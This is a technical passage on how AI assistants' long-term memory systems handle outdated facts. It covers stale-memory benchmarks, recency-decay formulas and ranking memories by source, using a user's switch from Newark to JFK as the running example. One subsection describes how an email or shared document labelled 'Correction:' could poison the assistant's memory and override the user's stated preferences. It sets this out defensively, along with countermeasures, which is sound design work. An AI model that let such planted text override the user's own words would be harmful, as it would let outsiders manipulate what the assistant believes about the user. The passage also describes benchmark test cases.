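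LightMem and Mem0 both ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older model that scored 8.7% without a memory system, so the table doesn't show how they would do with a stronger model. Even when LightMem retrieved the new message, it failed 56.1% of the direct questions, 99.0% of those worded as if the old fact were still true, and 78.6% of those that mentioned neither fact. Part of the problem arose during storage. When the new message arrived, LightMem found the old entry among the three most closely related ones in 60.5% of cases, but judged that only 3.3% of those old entries needed updating. CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues that a later section describes, scored 68.0% with the same model.

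Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 date from February and March 2026, and more capable models have come out since, so the scores are better evidence of which questions are hard than of how current models perform.

Some of the failures are also debatable. A person with a broken leg might still want a maintenance plan for their bike, yet a reply that provided one without mentioning the injury would fail. In another scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds that dry heat has driven a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The assistant is supposed to infer that the user has moved away, though many people would first wonder whether the user was on holiday.

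Because STALE leaves out explicit corrections such as "No, use JFK from now on", its scores don't estimate how often assistants mishandle them.

### How often an old entry is to blame

In the SAGE audit, Wang and colleagues traced 36 of 39 errors on updated facts to relevant memories missing from the top ten results. The questions came from HaluMem, a test based on long conversation histories. Only 6 of the 43 update questions had a detectable outdated value among the results.

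The pattern was more mixed on 18 update questions from LongMemEval, where the system made 13 errors. In 7 of them, the search ranked a needed memory below the top ten. In 4, the graph didn't connect a needed memory closely enough to the question. In the remaining 2, the model had all the evidence but still answered wrongly.

These counts suggest that a model more often fails to receive the correction than receives both values and chooses the old one. But they come from an early version of SAGE with a weak search. Across all 763 HaluMem questions in the audit, only 21.8% had at least one relevant memory in the top ten, and the search caused more than 90% of the errors on other kinds of question too. Most of the 36 errors may therefore have little to do with updates.

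The counts also don't show what took the missing memory's place. In one case, the results left out an entry recording that a person's health had gone from "Excellent" to "Poor", but included an older one about a change from "Good" to "Excellent". The model described the person's health as highly positive. The audit classifies this as a missing memory, but a user would see a stale answer.

Mullick and Tüzün also conclude that the main weakness is in the search, which has more trouble finding the right fact at all than ranking it highly. On LifecycleBench, 94.5% of questions passed when the right fact was anywhere in the top ten results.

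Stale entries probably cause a larger share of failures as search improves, because better search also finds more old statements, as the reranker did in the earlier test. In Mullick and Tüzün's comparison, A-MEM was the best at retrieving the right fact, which appeared in its top five results for 87.6% of questions, but it also had the highest rate of stale results, at 30.4%.

Mullick and Tüzün also report a pass rate of 75.8% when the retrieved facts were clean and 6.0% when they included stale ones. This difference overstates the harm to users, because passing depends on the retrieved facts rather than the final answer, and stale facts lower the pass rate almost by definition. In Deng and Sinchaisri's experiment, which is a better guide to the harm, two small models repeated the old value in 29% and 44% of exposed requests.

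All these figures come from constructed tests, so they show where memory systems can fail but not how often real users get stale answers. Builders will have to sample real conversations to measure that.

### Building a fair test

A test can overstate an assistant's accuracy by labelling the old version. If an entry reads "Newark (outdated)", the model only has to read the label. Yadav requires the old and new statements to be identical except for the value, so that only their order of arrival shows which is current. Removing a label from an earlier test lowered the accuracy of the compared systems by up to 14 percentage points.

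A model can sometimes tell which value is current from the values themselves. Yadav attributes the relatively low stale rate of 15% in a test of software versions to this, since the model could guess that the higher number was newer. Airports have no such order, but a model might still favour the better-known one. To cancel this out, half the test users can switch from Newark to JFK and the other half from JFK to Newark.

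Real users do say "from now on", though, so a test without such phrases measures the memory software more than everyday performance. Running the test with and without them shows how much the assistant depends on the user's wording.

A test that contains only plain changes rewards a system that always trusts the newest entry. These cases, all set after the switch to JFK, are harder to pass with one simple rule:

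| Case | What happens next | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain change | Nothing | "Which airport should you book my flights from?" | JFK |
| Old statement repeated | The software imports an old chat that says "I fly from Newark" | The same | JFK |
| False later claim | A travel site's email gives the user's home airport as Newark | The same | JFK |
| Question about the past | Nothing | "Which airport did I use before I switched?" | Newark |
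| Unanswerable question | Nothing | "Which airport does my sister fly from?" | The assistant doesn't know |

A system that always prefers the newest entry will fail on the imported chat and the travel site's email. Deleting the Newark entry works for the plain change, but the assistant then can't answer the question about the past.

Deng and Sinchaisri tested two of these cases. When they delivered the messages for 30% of the facts out of order, clean retrieval fell from 87.7% to 74.7%, because a late copy of an old message replaced a newer value. They also made 60 requests that had no answer in the store. Every search method without a separate check for missing answers filled the memory block with someone else's value.

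LifecycleBench suggests further cases. Users cancel plans, and appointments expire without anyone cancelling them. Users also think aloud, and "Thinking about moving to London" shouldn't replace "lives in Istanbul".

The tester should ask questions in a new conversation and repeat some of them several conversations later, to catch a correction that stops being applied. The tester should also vary the wording, as STALE does, because direct questions alone would have made Gemini look nearly reliable on changes to a single fact.

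The marking needs a rule for replies that mention both airports. A reply is correct if it presents JFK as the current airport and Newark as the former one, as in "You used to fly from Newark and now fly from JFK". It is incorrect if it presents both as current, as in "You fly from Newark or JFK".

### What LongMemEval and MemoryAgentBench cover

Wu and colleagues designed LongMemEval's 500 questions to test five abilities: finding a stated detail, combining several conversations, reasoning about time, keeping up with changes, and declining to answer when the information is missing. The standard conversation histories are about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens long. In a typical update question, the user mentions a family trip to Hawaii and later one to Paris, then asks where the most recent trip was. Thirty of the questions contain a false premise. For example, the user asks how many fish are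 in a tank they never mentioned.

LongMemEval includes 78 update questions, but it wasn't designed to measure stale exposure. Deng and Sinchaisri could label the old and new values exactly in only 32 of them. According to Mullick and Tüzün, LongMemEval's marking also accepts a reply that gives the old fact alongside the new one. Their system's score on update questions fell from 85.9% to 79.5% when it filtered out old facts, and they attribute the drop to this marking. But the same system wrongly retired some current values in a different test, so the marking may not explain the whole drop.

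*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds long texts to an assistant piece by piece. It tests accurate retrieval, learning new tasks from examples, understanding long texts, and selective forgetting, which means revising or discarding information that later evidence contradicts. The forgetting questions use texts of up to 262,000 tokens that contain pairs of contradictory facts, with the replacement always coming second. Some questions require a single fact, such as the country where a tool was created, and others require a chain of facts, such as who a person's spouse was and where that spouse died.

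In each pair, the original fact is true and the replacement is false, so a model's general knowledge may favour the original. This difficulty doesn't arise with a user's choice of airport. Hu and colleagues also instruct the assistant to prefer later information when facts conflict, so the questions test whether it can apply that rule, not whether it can recognise when the rule is wrong. An assistant that always believed the latest statement would follow the right rule for every pair, but it would also switch the user's airport back to Newark because of an email from a travel site.

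## Weighting memories by recency

The simplest remedy is to include each entry's date in the ranking, so that a newer entry ranks above an older one that matches the request about equally well. A developer can add this in a few lines of code, and the software doesn't have to detect that two entries conflict. But it also lowers the ranking of every old fact, including those that are still true.

### Two formulas for recency

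One common formula multiplies similarity by a weight that shrinks with age:

score = similarity × 2^(−age / half-life)

The half-life is the age at which the weight falls to one half. With a half-life of 30 days, an entry has its full score on the first day, half after 30 days, a quarter after 60 and an eighth after 90. Some software computes the same weight as e^(−λ × age), where λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life.

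The other formula adds the two scores:

score = w × similarity + (1 − w) × recency

Recency can again be 2^(−age / half-life), and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much similarity counts. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (Grofsky, 2025) uses defaults of 0.7 for w and 14 days for the half-life.

For language-model agents, this kind of scoring goes back to *Generative Agents*, which summed scores for recency, importance and relevance. Relevance was cosine similarity. For importance, a language model rated each new memory from 1 to 10, giving 2 to "cleaning up the room" and 8 to asking someone on a date. Recency fell by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the software last retrieved the memory, a half-life of just under six days. The software then rescaled each score to between 0 and 1 and gave all three equal weight. Without rescaling, similarities that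 all lie between 0.7 and 0.9 would have little effect on the ranking compared with recency scores spread from 0 to 1.

### When the old entry still wins

Suppose the correction is *a* days old and the Newark entry is *g* days older than that. With multiplication and a half-life of H, the old entry ranks first when

old similarity × 2^(−(a + g) / H) > new similarity × 2^(−a / H)

Dividing both sides by 2^(−a / H) removes *a*, because both entries lose the same share of their score each day. Rearranging what remains and taking the base-2 logarithm gives

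g < H × log2(old similarity / new similarity)

In the airport example, 0.86 / 0.78 is about 1.103, and its base-2 logarithm is about 0.141. Multiplying that by 30 days gives about 4.2 days, so the correction to JFK ranks first if the user made it a week after asking for Newark, but not if they made it after three days.

The larger the difference in similarity, the larger the difference in age needed to offset it. If a question mentions Newark and the old entry has a similarity score of 0.90 and the new one 0.60, the old entry ranks higher unless it is at least 17.5 days older.

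The gap that matters is also between the correction and the newest copy of the old fact. "Booked the user's flight from Newark to Denver", which scored 0.83 in the earlier example, outranks the correction if the software stored it less than 2.7 days before the correction. A copy stored after the correction is a bigger problem. If the assistant summarises last month's conversations overnight and writes "User books flights from Newark", that summary becomes the newest entry about airports, and recency weighting increases its lead over the correction.

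Under multiplication, once the correction outranks an entry it stays ahead, as long as the similarities and dates don't change. This isn't true of the weighted sum. The table below uses w = 0.7 and a half-life of 30 days, for a user who asked for Newark 60 days before correcting it:

| Age of the correction | Newark, multiplied | JFK, multiplied | Newark, weighted sum | JFK, weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
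| 0 days | 0.215 | 0.780 | 0.677 | 0.846 |
| 30 days | 0.108 | 0.390 | 0.640 | 0.696 |
| 90 days | 0.027 | 0.098 | 0.611 | 0.584 |

As both entries age, their recency scores approach zero and the gap between them disappears, while Newark's advantage in similarity stays the same. In this example, Newark returns to the top about 60 days after the correction, even though nobody has said anything new about airports. To the user, the assistant would seem to have learned the correction and then forgotten it.

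### Old facts that are still true

Suppose the store contains "User is allergic to peanuts", and the user asks for a restaurant recommendation. The note is 120 days old and has a similarity of 0.90 to the request. With a half-life of 30 days, four half-lives have passed, so its score is 0.90 × 1/16, or about 0.056. A trivial note from yesterday with a similarity of 0.30 scores 0.29. Five such notes would fill a memory block with five places and keep the allergy out.

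In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) warn that their own system, which estimates how quickly each memory goes out of date, could misjudge a medical or financial fact as short-lived. The assistant could then lose the fact without anyone noticing. They recommend an explicit retention policy for sensitive memories instead of relying on the estimate.

A longer half-life protects the allergy note but weakens the correction. For the note to outrank yesterday's trivial one, the half-life has to be more than 75 days, but then the old airport outranks JFK whenever the gap between the two airport memories is under about 10.6 days. If the allergy note is a year old, the half-life has to be about 230 days, which raises that threshold to 32 days. For JFK to outrank the old airport after a gap of one day, the half-life has to be about a week, which leaves the allergy note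 with a score of practically zero.

The weighted sum penalizes old facts less, because age can lower only the recency part of the score. With w = 0.7, the 120-day-old allergy note scores 0.65 and yesterday's trivial note scores 0.50. For the same reason, the old Newark memory can still override the user's correction.

Another option is to limit how far age can reduce a score. Mem0's *Memory Decay* documentation describes an optional multiplier between 0.3 and 1.5. The top of this range is five times the bottom, so a note stored a moment ago can outrank an idle one that is more than four times as relevant, although Mem0 says the range is too narrow to dominate relevance. For example, a new trivial note with a relevance of 0.30 would score 0.45, while an allergy note with a relevance of 0.90 would score 0.27 at the minimum multiplier.

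Setting a minimum similarity before applying recency would help more here. Mem0 applies the developer's relevance threshold first, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove the trivial note and keep the allergy. It would also keep both airport entries, which could then be ranked by recency.

### OpenClaw's decay setting

OpenClaw multiplies a memory's score by a factor that shrinks as the memory ages. The mid-2026 version of its *Memory configuration reference* lists this decay as an option that halves the score every 30 days by default. The documentation recommends switching it on when an assistant has months of daily notes and old information keeps outranking new.

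Decay lowers the scores only of daily notes with a date in the file name. MEMORY.md and other undated notes in the memory folder keep their full score, so an allergy recorded there doesn't fade with age. But this exemption can favor an outdated fact over the user's correction. Suppose MEMORY.md contains the Newark preference and a daily note contains the correction to JFK. Newark stays at 0.86, while JFK starts at 0.78 and falls to 0.39 after a month. Decay will keep widening the gap until someone edits MEMORY.md.

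### Choosing a half-life and a weight

Half-lives vary widely. Those already mentioned are six, 14 and 30 days, and Mullick and Tüzün use between 4 and 19 days depending on the kind of fact. They use 12 days for health, so a health fact keeps less than 0.01% of its weight after six months.

Settings that work on one store can fail on another. With its default settings, Grofsky's formula put the newest relevant entry in the top ten for all three requests on a small artificial set of security logs. The same settings failed on both requests he tried on 849,579 simulated logon and logoff records. Both requests succeeded when he shortened the half-life to 3 days and lowered w to 0.3.

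The failure probably occurred because the records are so close together in time. They cover 71 weeks and average more than one per minute. With a half-life of 14 days and w = 0.7, an entry that is an hour newer than another gains at most 0.0006, and a similarity difference of 0.001 is enough to cancel that. Few users correct a preference within the hour, but a coding assistant that records every change to a file could have the same problem.

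It is safer to test several settings on real corrections, along with some old facts that are still true, than to copy a default. In *EvolveMem* (2026), a language model diagnoses errors and then adjusts the search settings, including the half-life. It can choose different settings for different kinds of question, and leaving the half-life empty turns off recency weighting.

The shape of the curve seems to matter less. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) favours a Weibull curve, which has an extra setting that can make the weight drop quickly at first or hold steady for a while before it falls. *Chronofy* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) compared five shapes and kept the exponential one, the formula above, because the Weibull curve brought only marginal gains on some measures. The exponential curve also has a practical advantage for corrections. It is the only shape for which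 the ranking of two entries depends on the gap between their ages and not on how long ago both were written.

### Which date to use

An entry can have at least three dates: when the user made the statement, when the software stored it, and when the software last retrieved it. The first two are usually close together, but they differ when a user imports old conversations. In the earlier test case, an imported chat contains "I fly from Newark". This entry has the newest storage date of any entry about airports, even though the user may have made the statement a year ago. Ranking entries by statement date instead would put the correction above it.

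Using the last-retrieved date causes a different problem, because each search makes the entries it returns look new again. *Generative Agents* measures recency this way, which suits a simulation of what a character has on their mind. Mem0 also records each retrieval in a memory's history, which holds up to 20, and gives recently used memories a higher multiplier. Its documentation contrasts a coffee order, which is useful every morning, with the name of a project from last quarter.

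Frequent use is a poor sign that a fact is current. Suppose a user who books flights most weeks asked for Newark in January and switches to JFK in June. If the software weights memories by when the user stated them, JFK easily outranks Newark because it is five months newer. Newark can outrank JFK if the software uses the last retrieval date instead, since it may have read the Newark entry two days before the correction, which is within the 4.2-day limit.

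The next search makes this worse. If it returns only one entry, it returns Newark and resets its age to zero, while the correction continues to age. If it returns both, it resets both ages, and similarity alone decides their order in the following search. Li and colleagues found that repeatedly retrieving an old memory didn't strengthen it, but that result may not hold for a system that resets a memory's age on each retrieval.

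A builder can avoid the loop by ranking memories by statement date and using the last-retrieved date only for other purposes, such as deciding which entries to move to cheaper storage.

Automated tests need a fixed date for "today". Grofsky measures age from the newest entry in the store to get the same result on every run. Changing the reference date doesn't affect the ranking with multiplication, because it scales all the scores equally. But with a weighted sum it can change which entry comes first, so a test that passes this month may fail next month with the same data.

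### How many candidates to fetch

Most systems run the similarity search first and then apply recency, which can reorder the results but can't add to them. In the earlier example with five Newark entries, the correction ranked sixth, so software that fetches five entries before applying decay will never retrieve it. By default, OpenClaw multiplies the size of its candidate pool by four. Mem0 fetches three times as many candidates as the developer requested, with a minimum of 50.

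Even 50 can be too few in a large store. Grofsky searched 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities with five requests, such as "latest SQL injection vulnerabilities", and recorded where the newest relevant description ranked. The half-life was 14 days:

| Topic | Similarity alone | Weighted sum, w = 0.7 | Weighted sum, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 90 | 5 | 2 |
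| Buffer overflow | 85 | 15 | 5 |
| Remote code execution | 439 | 57 | 25 |
| Privilege escalation | 2,173 | 314 | 104 |

Similarity alone never put the newest description in the top ten. Sorting the 50 most similar descriptions by date succeeded for one topic, because only one of the newest descriptions was among those 50. Scoring the whole collection with the weighted sum succeeded for two topics with w = 0.7 and three with w = 0.3, but it also returned more off-topic results. The share of the top ten that mentioned the right kind of vulnerability fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with w = 0.7 and 68% with w = 0.3.

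Five requests are too few to estimate a success rate, and finding the newest of several hundred vulnerabilities is a different task from finding the current value of one fact. A correction in a personal store will usually rank higher than 2,173rd in similarity to the request. Still, Grofsky's conclusion that recency has to influence which candidates the search fetches, as well as how it orders them, applies to any large store. A builder could do this by running a second similarity search over only the past month's entries and merging the two sets of results.

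### Tests on changed facts

Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, tested recency directly on 130 changes taken from fixes to open-source software. Each change had a statement of the old value, a statement of the new one, and a question whose right answer was the new value. He put all the old statements into one store, followed by all the new ones, and compared several ways of choosing what the model would see:

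| Method | Correct | Stale answers | Questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 61.5% | 36.1% | 130 |
| Similarity search with a reranker | 59.2% | 37.7% | 129 |
| Search results sorted by date | 50.8% | 0.8% | 72 |
| Reranker told to prefer recent entries | 59.2% | 41.5% | 129 |

Sorting by date almost eliminated stale answers, but the model attempted only 72 of the 130 questions, despite instructions not to decline any. About 66 of those answers were correct, so the method worked well when the model had the relevant memory, but apparently that memory was often missing. Yadav attributes this to the sort promoting recent statements about other subjects, which push the relevant one out of the memory block. He didn't check this for each question, but it is consistent with the number of refusals.

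Sorting by date is the extreme case of recency weighting, and multiplication gets closer to it as the half-life gets shorter. The test also favoured sorting by date, because every new statement arrived after every old one. In practice, some facts change early and others never change, so the newest entries in the store will often be irrelevant.

The reranker that was told to prefer recent entries gave about seven more stale answers than plain search, though this was a single run with a small model. A stronger model might follow the instruction more reliably.

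Bhandari and colleagues found that a single decay rate made almost no difference overall. Their test has 1,320 questions about memories that range from passing remarks to stable knowledge, asked up to 60 sessions later. Applying one rate to all memories raised the accuracy of an embedding search from 37.0% to 37.5%. They attribute the small gain to the single rate lowering the rank of lasting facts along with short-lived ones. Their own system, which varies the rate by memory type, did no better on this measure, at 37.1%.

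All three of these systems used the text of the top memory as the answer. Accuracy was much higher, at 62.7%, when a language model read the top ten memories and wrote a reply. It rose to 67.2% when the prompt also included the age of each memory and advice on how long different kinds of information last. Ages can therefore help the model even where they do little to improve the ranking.

### When decay helps and when it harms

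Syed and colleagues tested decay on ICEWS14 and GDELT, two large collections of dated political events. The task was to predict the missing part of an event from earlier events. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer. A right answer in first place counts as 1, and one in fourth place as 0.25.

| Method | ICEWS14 | GDELT |
|---|---|---|
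| Ignoring age | 0.556 | 0.197 |
| Recency alone | 0.542 | 0.105 |
| Decay multiplied by relevance, slowest rate reported | 0.538 | 0.276 |
| Decay multiplied by relevance, best rate | 0.608 | 0.293 |

Ranking memories by recency alone was worse than ignoring age in both collections, and on GDELT it cut the score nearly in half. Combining decay with a measure of relevance gave the best results, but only when the decay rate was suitable. On ICEWS14, the slowest decay did worse than no decay.

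The best decay rate was 10 on ICEWS14 and 0.3 on GDELT. Both contain political events, so the difference may reflect how each collection counts time as much as how quickly the facts change. The best rates were hard to predict. Syed and colleagues give a patient's vital signs as an example of information that needs rapid decay, with a rate of about 5, but in their test on hospital records the best rate was 0.001 for vital signs and 0 for diagnoses.

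Favouring recent text can harm the final answers too. On 897 questions about the news, a model answered 45.0% correctly with ordinary similarity search and 38.1% when the search favoured newer passages. Many such questions concern a particular time in the past, so the newest passage is the wrong one. When Syed and colleagues favoured passages close to the date each question was about, using dates supplied with the test, accuracy rose to 48.8%. When software had to work out the dates from the questions, it succeeded for only 37.8% of the questions, and accuracy was 45.9%.

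Users also ask assistants about the past, as in "Which airport did I use before I switched?" Answering that requires the Newark entry, which recency weighting ranks lower. For such questions, the software should turn recency weighting off or measure each entry's distance from the date in question instead of from today.

Decay is also a poor match for corrections. Syed and colleagues justify the exponential formula with a model of quantities that drift around an average, such as the level of potassium in a patient's blood. A six-month-old reading is weak evidence of today's level, and it weakened gradually. They acknowledge that the formula can't represent a sudden change. A user's switch from Newark to JFK is sudden: the old entry was as reliable the day before the correction as on the day the user wrote it, and a day later it was wrong. Any half-life that made the entry worthless overnight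 would do the same to everything else the user said on the day they wrote it.

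## Ranking memories by source and by type

Recency weighting treats a correction like anything else the user wrote that day. A builder can set the correction apart by also recording each memory's source and the type of information it holds. The builder can then use the source to rank the user's own words above an email or one of the assistant's guesses, and the type to keep an allergy in use for years but discard a boarding gate after a day.

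### What to record about each entry

An entry's provenance is the record of where it came from, when, and what the software derived it from. In *Agent Zero Memory*, Zhu and Wu (2026) describe their company's memory system, which attaches to every item an origin, a creation time that never changes, and a pointer to the evidence, such as the original message. The origin takes one of five values, including dialogue, document and inference.

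Ranking needs a few more fields. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MemConflict*, recommend storing the conditions under which a fact applies as well as its source and its place in time. For the airport correction, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The signed-in user | Ranking by source |
| Route | Typed in the chat | Separating the user's own words from pasted or imported text |
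| Date stated | 3 June | Ordering statements from the same source |
| Date stored | 4 June | Spotting old text that arrived late |
| Evidence | A link to the message | Checking what the user really wrote |
| Derived from | Nothing | Giving a summary no more trust than its sources |
| Subject | The user | Keeping a sister's airport out of the answer |
| Condition | None | Separating "for work trips" from "always" |
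| Corrects | The Newark entry | Linking the new value to the old one |

The software has the values for the first six fields when it creates the entry, so it should fill them in itself. Only the last three require a language model to interpret the message.

A link to the evidence is useless if the evidence has been deleted. Zhu and Wu point out that Memobase, a competing system that keeps a profile of each user, deletes the original messages after processing them. If it extracts the wrong airport, nobody can check it against the original message.

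The record should also separate the evidence for a fact from its consequences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of provenance in AI agents, note that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. For example, if an assistant made a booking from Newark because of a stored preference, that booking isn't evidence for the preference.

### A starting order

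For a user's preferences, a reasonable order from most to least trusted is:

1. an explicit correction by the user
2. any other statement by the user
3. an observation from a tool, such as a booking system
4. a document, such as an email or an uploaded itinerary
5. the assistant's own inference
6. a summary the assistant wrote

Summaries rank last because they combine several sources and often leave out their dates and conditions. A summary that links to its sources could instead take the rank of its lowest-ranked source.

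The order works for preferences because the user decides what they are. For other facts, the user may only be repeating what they read or remember, and another source is better:

| Question | Best source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which airport should the assistant book from? | The user's latest instruction | It is the user's choice |
| When does Friday's flight leave? | The airline's booking system | The airline may have changed the time |
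| When does the user's passport expire? | A scan of the passport | The user may misremember the date |
| Which airport did the last trip start from? | The booking record | The user may have changed plans after discussing the trip |

In the top two ranks, a correction should outrank the statement it corrects, but a later statement from the same user should be able to replace it. Suppose the user switches to JFK in June and writes in December, "I've moved to Boston, so I fly from Logan now." The software may store this as an ordinary statement because it doesn't begin with "no" or mention JFK. If corrections always outrank statements, the assistant will keep booking from JFK.

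### A weight or a strict order

A builder can apply the order by multiplying each entry's similarity by a weight for its source. With weights of 1.0 for corrections and 0.9 for other user statements, the airport entries score:

- JFK: 0.78 × 1.0 = 0.780
- Newark: 0.86 × 0.9 = 0.774

The JFK entry scores only slightly higher. If a slightly different request gives the Newark entry a similarity of 0.88, its score rises to 0.792 and the assistant chooses Newark again.

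When corrections have a weight of 1.0, the correction wins only if

weight for statements < similarity of the correction / similarity of the old statement

In the first example, the limit is 0.78 / 0.86, or about 0.907. If the question names Newark, the similarities might be 0.60 and 0.90, which would make the limit about 0.667. Lowering the weight to 0.6 would cover both cases, but it would also lower the score of every other statement the user has made. "I'm allergic to peanuts", with a similarity of 0.90 to a restaurant request, would score 0.54. An irrelevant correction such as "Call me Sam, not Samuel" would outrank it with a similarity of 0.55.

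A strict order ignores similarity and puts any correction above any statement. Across the whole store this would be a disaster, because the user's corrections about seats, names and hotel chains would all rank above the peanut allergy. A strict order is safe only among entries about the same fact. The software can apply it in four steps:

1. Fetch a generous number of entries by similarity.
2. Group those that concern the same fact, using a label such as "user, departure airport".
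3. In each group, choose the current entry by source, and by date where the sources rank equally.
4. Rank the groups by the highest similarity of any entry in them.

In the airport example, the Newark entry gives its group a score of 0.86, and the software puts the JFK entry in the Newark entry's place. The old entry's better wording helps the search find the correction. This works even for a question that names Newark, provided the software fetches both entries or looks up the rest of the group by its label.

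A strict order can remove true facts if the software groups entries incorrectly. If it groups "My parents live near Newark airport" with entries about a different fact, the strict order will drop that entry from the memory block, whereas a weight would only move it down. The strict order therefore makes sense where the software is confident that two entries concern the same fact, and a mild weight makes sense elsewhere.

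### When the newest statement should not win

Date is a sensible tie-breaker only if the user's situation has changed. Tao and colleagues built a test around three kinds of conflict, two of which a newest-wins rule gets wrong:

- In a dynamic conflict, a fact has changed, as when a user moves house. The newest value is right.
- In a static conflict, a later conversation contradicts a fact that can't change, such as the user's birthplace. The test treats the later value as false.
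- In a conditional conflict, both values are right in different circumstances. A user might drink coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

The airport preference could involve any of these. "No, use JFK from now on" is dynamic. A later chat that gives a different airport for a trip the user has already taken is static. "Use JFK for work and Newark when I visit my parents" is conditional, and a system that keeps only the latest value would lose one of the two airports.

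The researchers simulated 12 users, with about 52 conversations and 124 questions each, and added similar facts about other people in the users' lives. They asked each question straight after the conversation that introduced the conflict. The table shows how often six memory systems answered correctly:

| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% | 55.4% |
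| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% | 48.7% |
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% | 44.5% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% | 36.1% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% | 35.5% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 28.2% |

LangMem was the best system at following changes, but it was the worst on conditional conflicts and tied for worst on static ones, as one would expect of software that readily replaces old values with new ones. Its search returned the right memory in the top three results for 78.4% of the dynamic questions, so many of its errors on those questions came after retrieval.

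Static conflicts were the hardest on average. Memobase answered 41.7% of them correctly but recognised the contradiction in only 6.9%, so a correct answer doesn't show that a system recognised the contradiction. No system recognised more than about a quarter of the contradictions.

The high scores on conditional conflicts probably overstate what the systems can do. The test questions name one of the values and ask when it applies, as in "When does the user like to drink milk?" Naming the value helps the search find the right entry. A real request would more often be "Order me a drink", and the assistant would have to notice the time of day.

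The static test is also simpler than real life, because the first value is always the true one. A user who writes "I was born in Boston, not Chicago" may be correcting an extraction error, in which case the later value is right. When a fact can't change, a new value means that one of the two entries is wrong, and the dates don't show which. The software should keep both and check their sources, because an explicit correction from the user should override the earlier value but a passing mention in an old email shouldn't.

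### Text that is labelled as a correction

In an earlier test case, a travel site's email gave the user's home airport as Newark. Suppose the email had read, "Correction: this customer's home airport is Newark." If a language model assigns the source rank by reading the text, it may give this entry the highest rank in the store. Anyone who could email the user or share a document with them could then change what the assistant believes about them, by accident or on purpose.

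A memory's rank should depend on how its text reached the assistant. Only a correction that the signed-in user writes to the assistant can outrank the user's earlier statements. The same words in an email count as a document, so they don't outrank those statements.

Pasted text is harder to handle because it arrives by the same route as the user's own words, as when the user copies the travel site's email into the chat and asks for a summary. The software should mark quoted passages as documents where it can recognise them, and have the assistant ask the user to confirm any lasting change they contain. Tool output can also mix sources. A booking system is a good source for the time of a flight, but a stranger's free-text comment in that system is no better a source than an email.

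The assistant should still tell the user when a document conflicts with a saved preference. If the user's employer sends a new travel policy that requires departures from Newark, the assistant should mention the conflict with the JFK preference and ask before changing the preference.

### Trust that follows an entry into its summaries

Checking the source once isn't enough if the assistant later rewrites the text. It might turn the travel site's email into "User's home airport is Newark", which looks like an ordinary fact about the user.

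Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, deal with this in a memory that several AI agents share. Their software records what each entry came from and traces that record back to the original sources. It then ranks entries by

score = similarity × trust

Trust is the product of six factors and lies between 0 and 1. The factors include the reliability of the original source, the reliability of the agent that wrote the entry, and the changes the text has gone through. If the email has a trust of 0.4, a summary of it can't have a higher trust, however well written it is. With a similarity of 0.88, the summary scores at most about 0.35, far below a trusted JFK correction at 0.78.

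MAP-Graph removes entries that an agent isn't allowed to read before ranking the rest. If it only lowered their scores, a private entry that matched the request closely enough could still get through. Removing low-trust entries as well would deprive the agents of evidence that is weaker but still usable. The same reasoning supports giving less weight to memories from doubtful sources and excluding those from sources the assistant must never use.

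On 2,700 simulated workplace tasks, MAP-Graph had a success rate of 94.96%. It chose exactly the right response, such as allowing an action, blocking it or checking again, in 72.70% of tasks. The tasks came with labels for trust and risk, so the result doesn't show that software can assign those labels correctly. MAP-Graph also doesn't detect contradictions. If the user's statements about Newark and JFK are equally trusted, Newark still ranks first on similarity.

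### Evidence, clues and claims

*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MEMIR, a system that sorts memory by the role each piece of text plays. MEMIR stores the user's original words as evidence, and names, dates and topics as clues for searching. It also stores claims, which are the only entries the model may treat as facts. Every claim must link to the words that support it. When a search finds evidence or a clue, the software follows the link to the claim and discards results that don't lead to one.

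The travel assistant's search could use the word "Newark" in an old trip record as a clue to find the claim "User wants flights booked from JFK, not Newark", but the model couldn't treat that word as a preference.

Jin and colleagues tested MEMIR on BEAM, a set of long conversations with questions about ten abilities. MEMIR scored 32.3 out of 100 on resolving contradictions, compared with 20.6 for the next best system, and 58.4 on updated knowledge, compared with 55.0. The gain on contradictions is large, but the test had only 400 questions across all ten abilities, and MEMIR still handled most contradictions badly. Requiring support removes unsupported claims, but it doesn't help choose between Newark and JFK, because the user said both.

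### Combining several signals

A single score can combine source, date and similarity, and the best balance depends on the question. *AssoMem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines relevance, importance and time match. Relevance is the usual similarity to the question. Importance comes from a memory's connections in a network of related memories. Time match compares a date mentioned in the question with each memory's date, so for a question about March it favours memories from March over the newest ones.

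The software learns a separate set of weights for each type of question. On LongMemEval, the top ten results contained 84.96% of the useful messages. With the same weights for every question, that share fell to 81.80%, and the share of correct answers fell from 69.17% to 58.89%. Removing the time signal lowered the share of useful messages in the top ten more, to 78.37%.

None of the three signals measures how trustworthy a source is, and the importance score could make the airport problem worse. Five similar entries about Newark would connect to one another in the network and probably raise one another's scores, while the single JFK correction would have fewer neighbours. A builder who adds an importance score should first merge entries that come from the same original statement.

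### Separate stores

Separating memories by type can help even before they are ranked. If preferences, documents and tool logs are in separate stores, the software can search each store and reserve places in the memory block for its results. A week of logs then can't push out the preference "always target Java 11", because logs can fill only the places reserved for logs.

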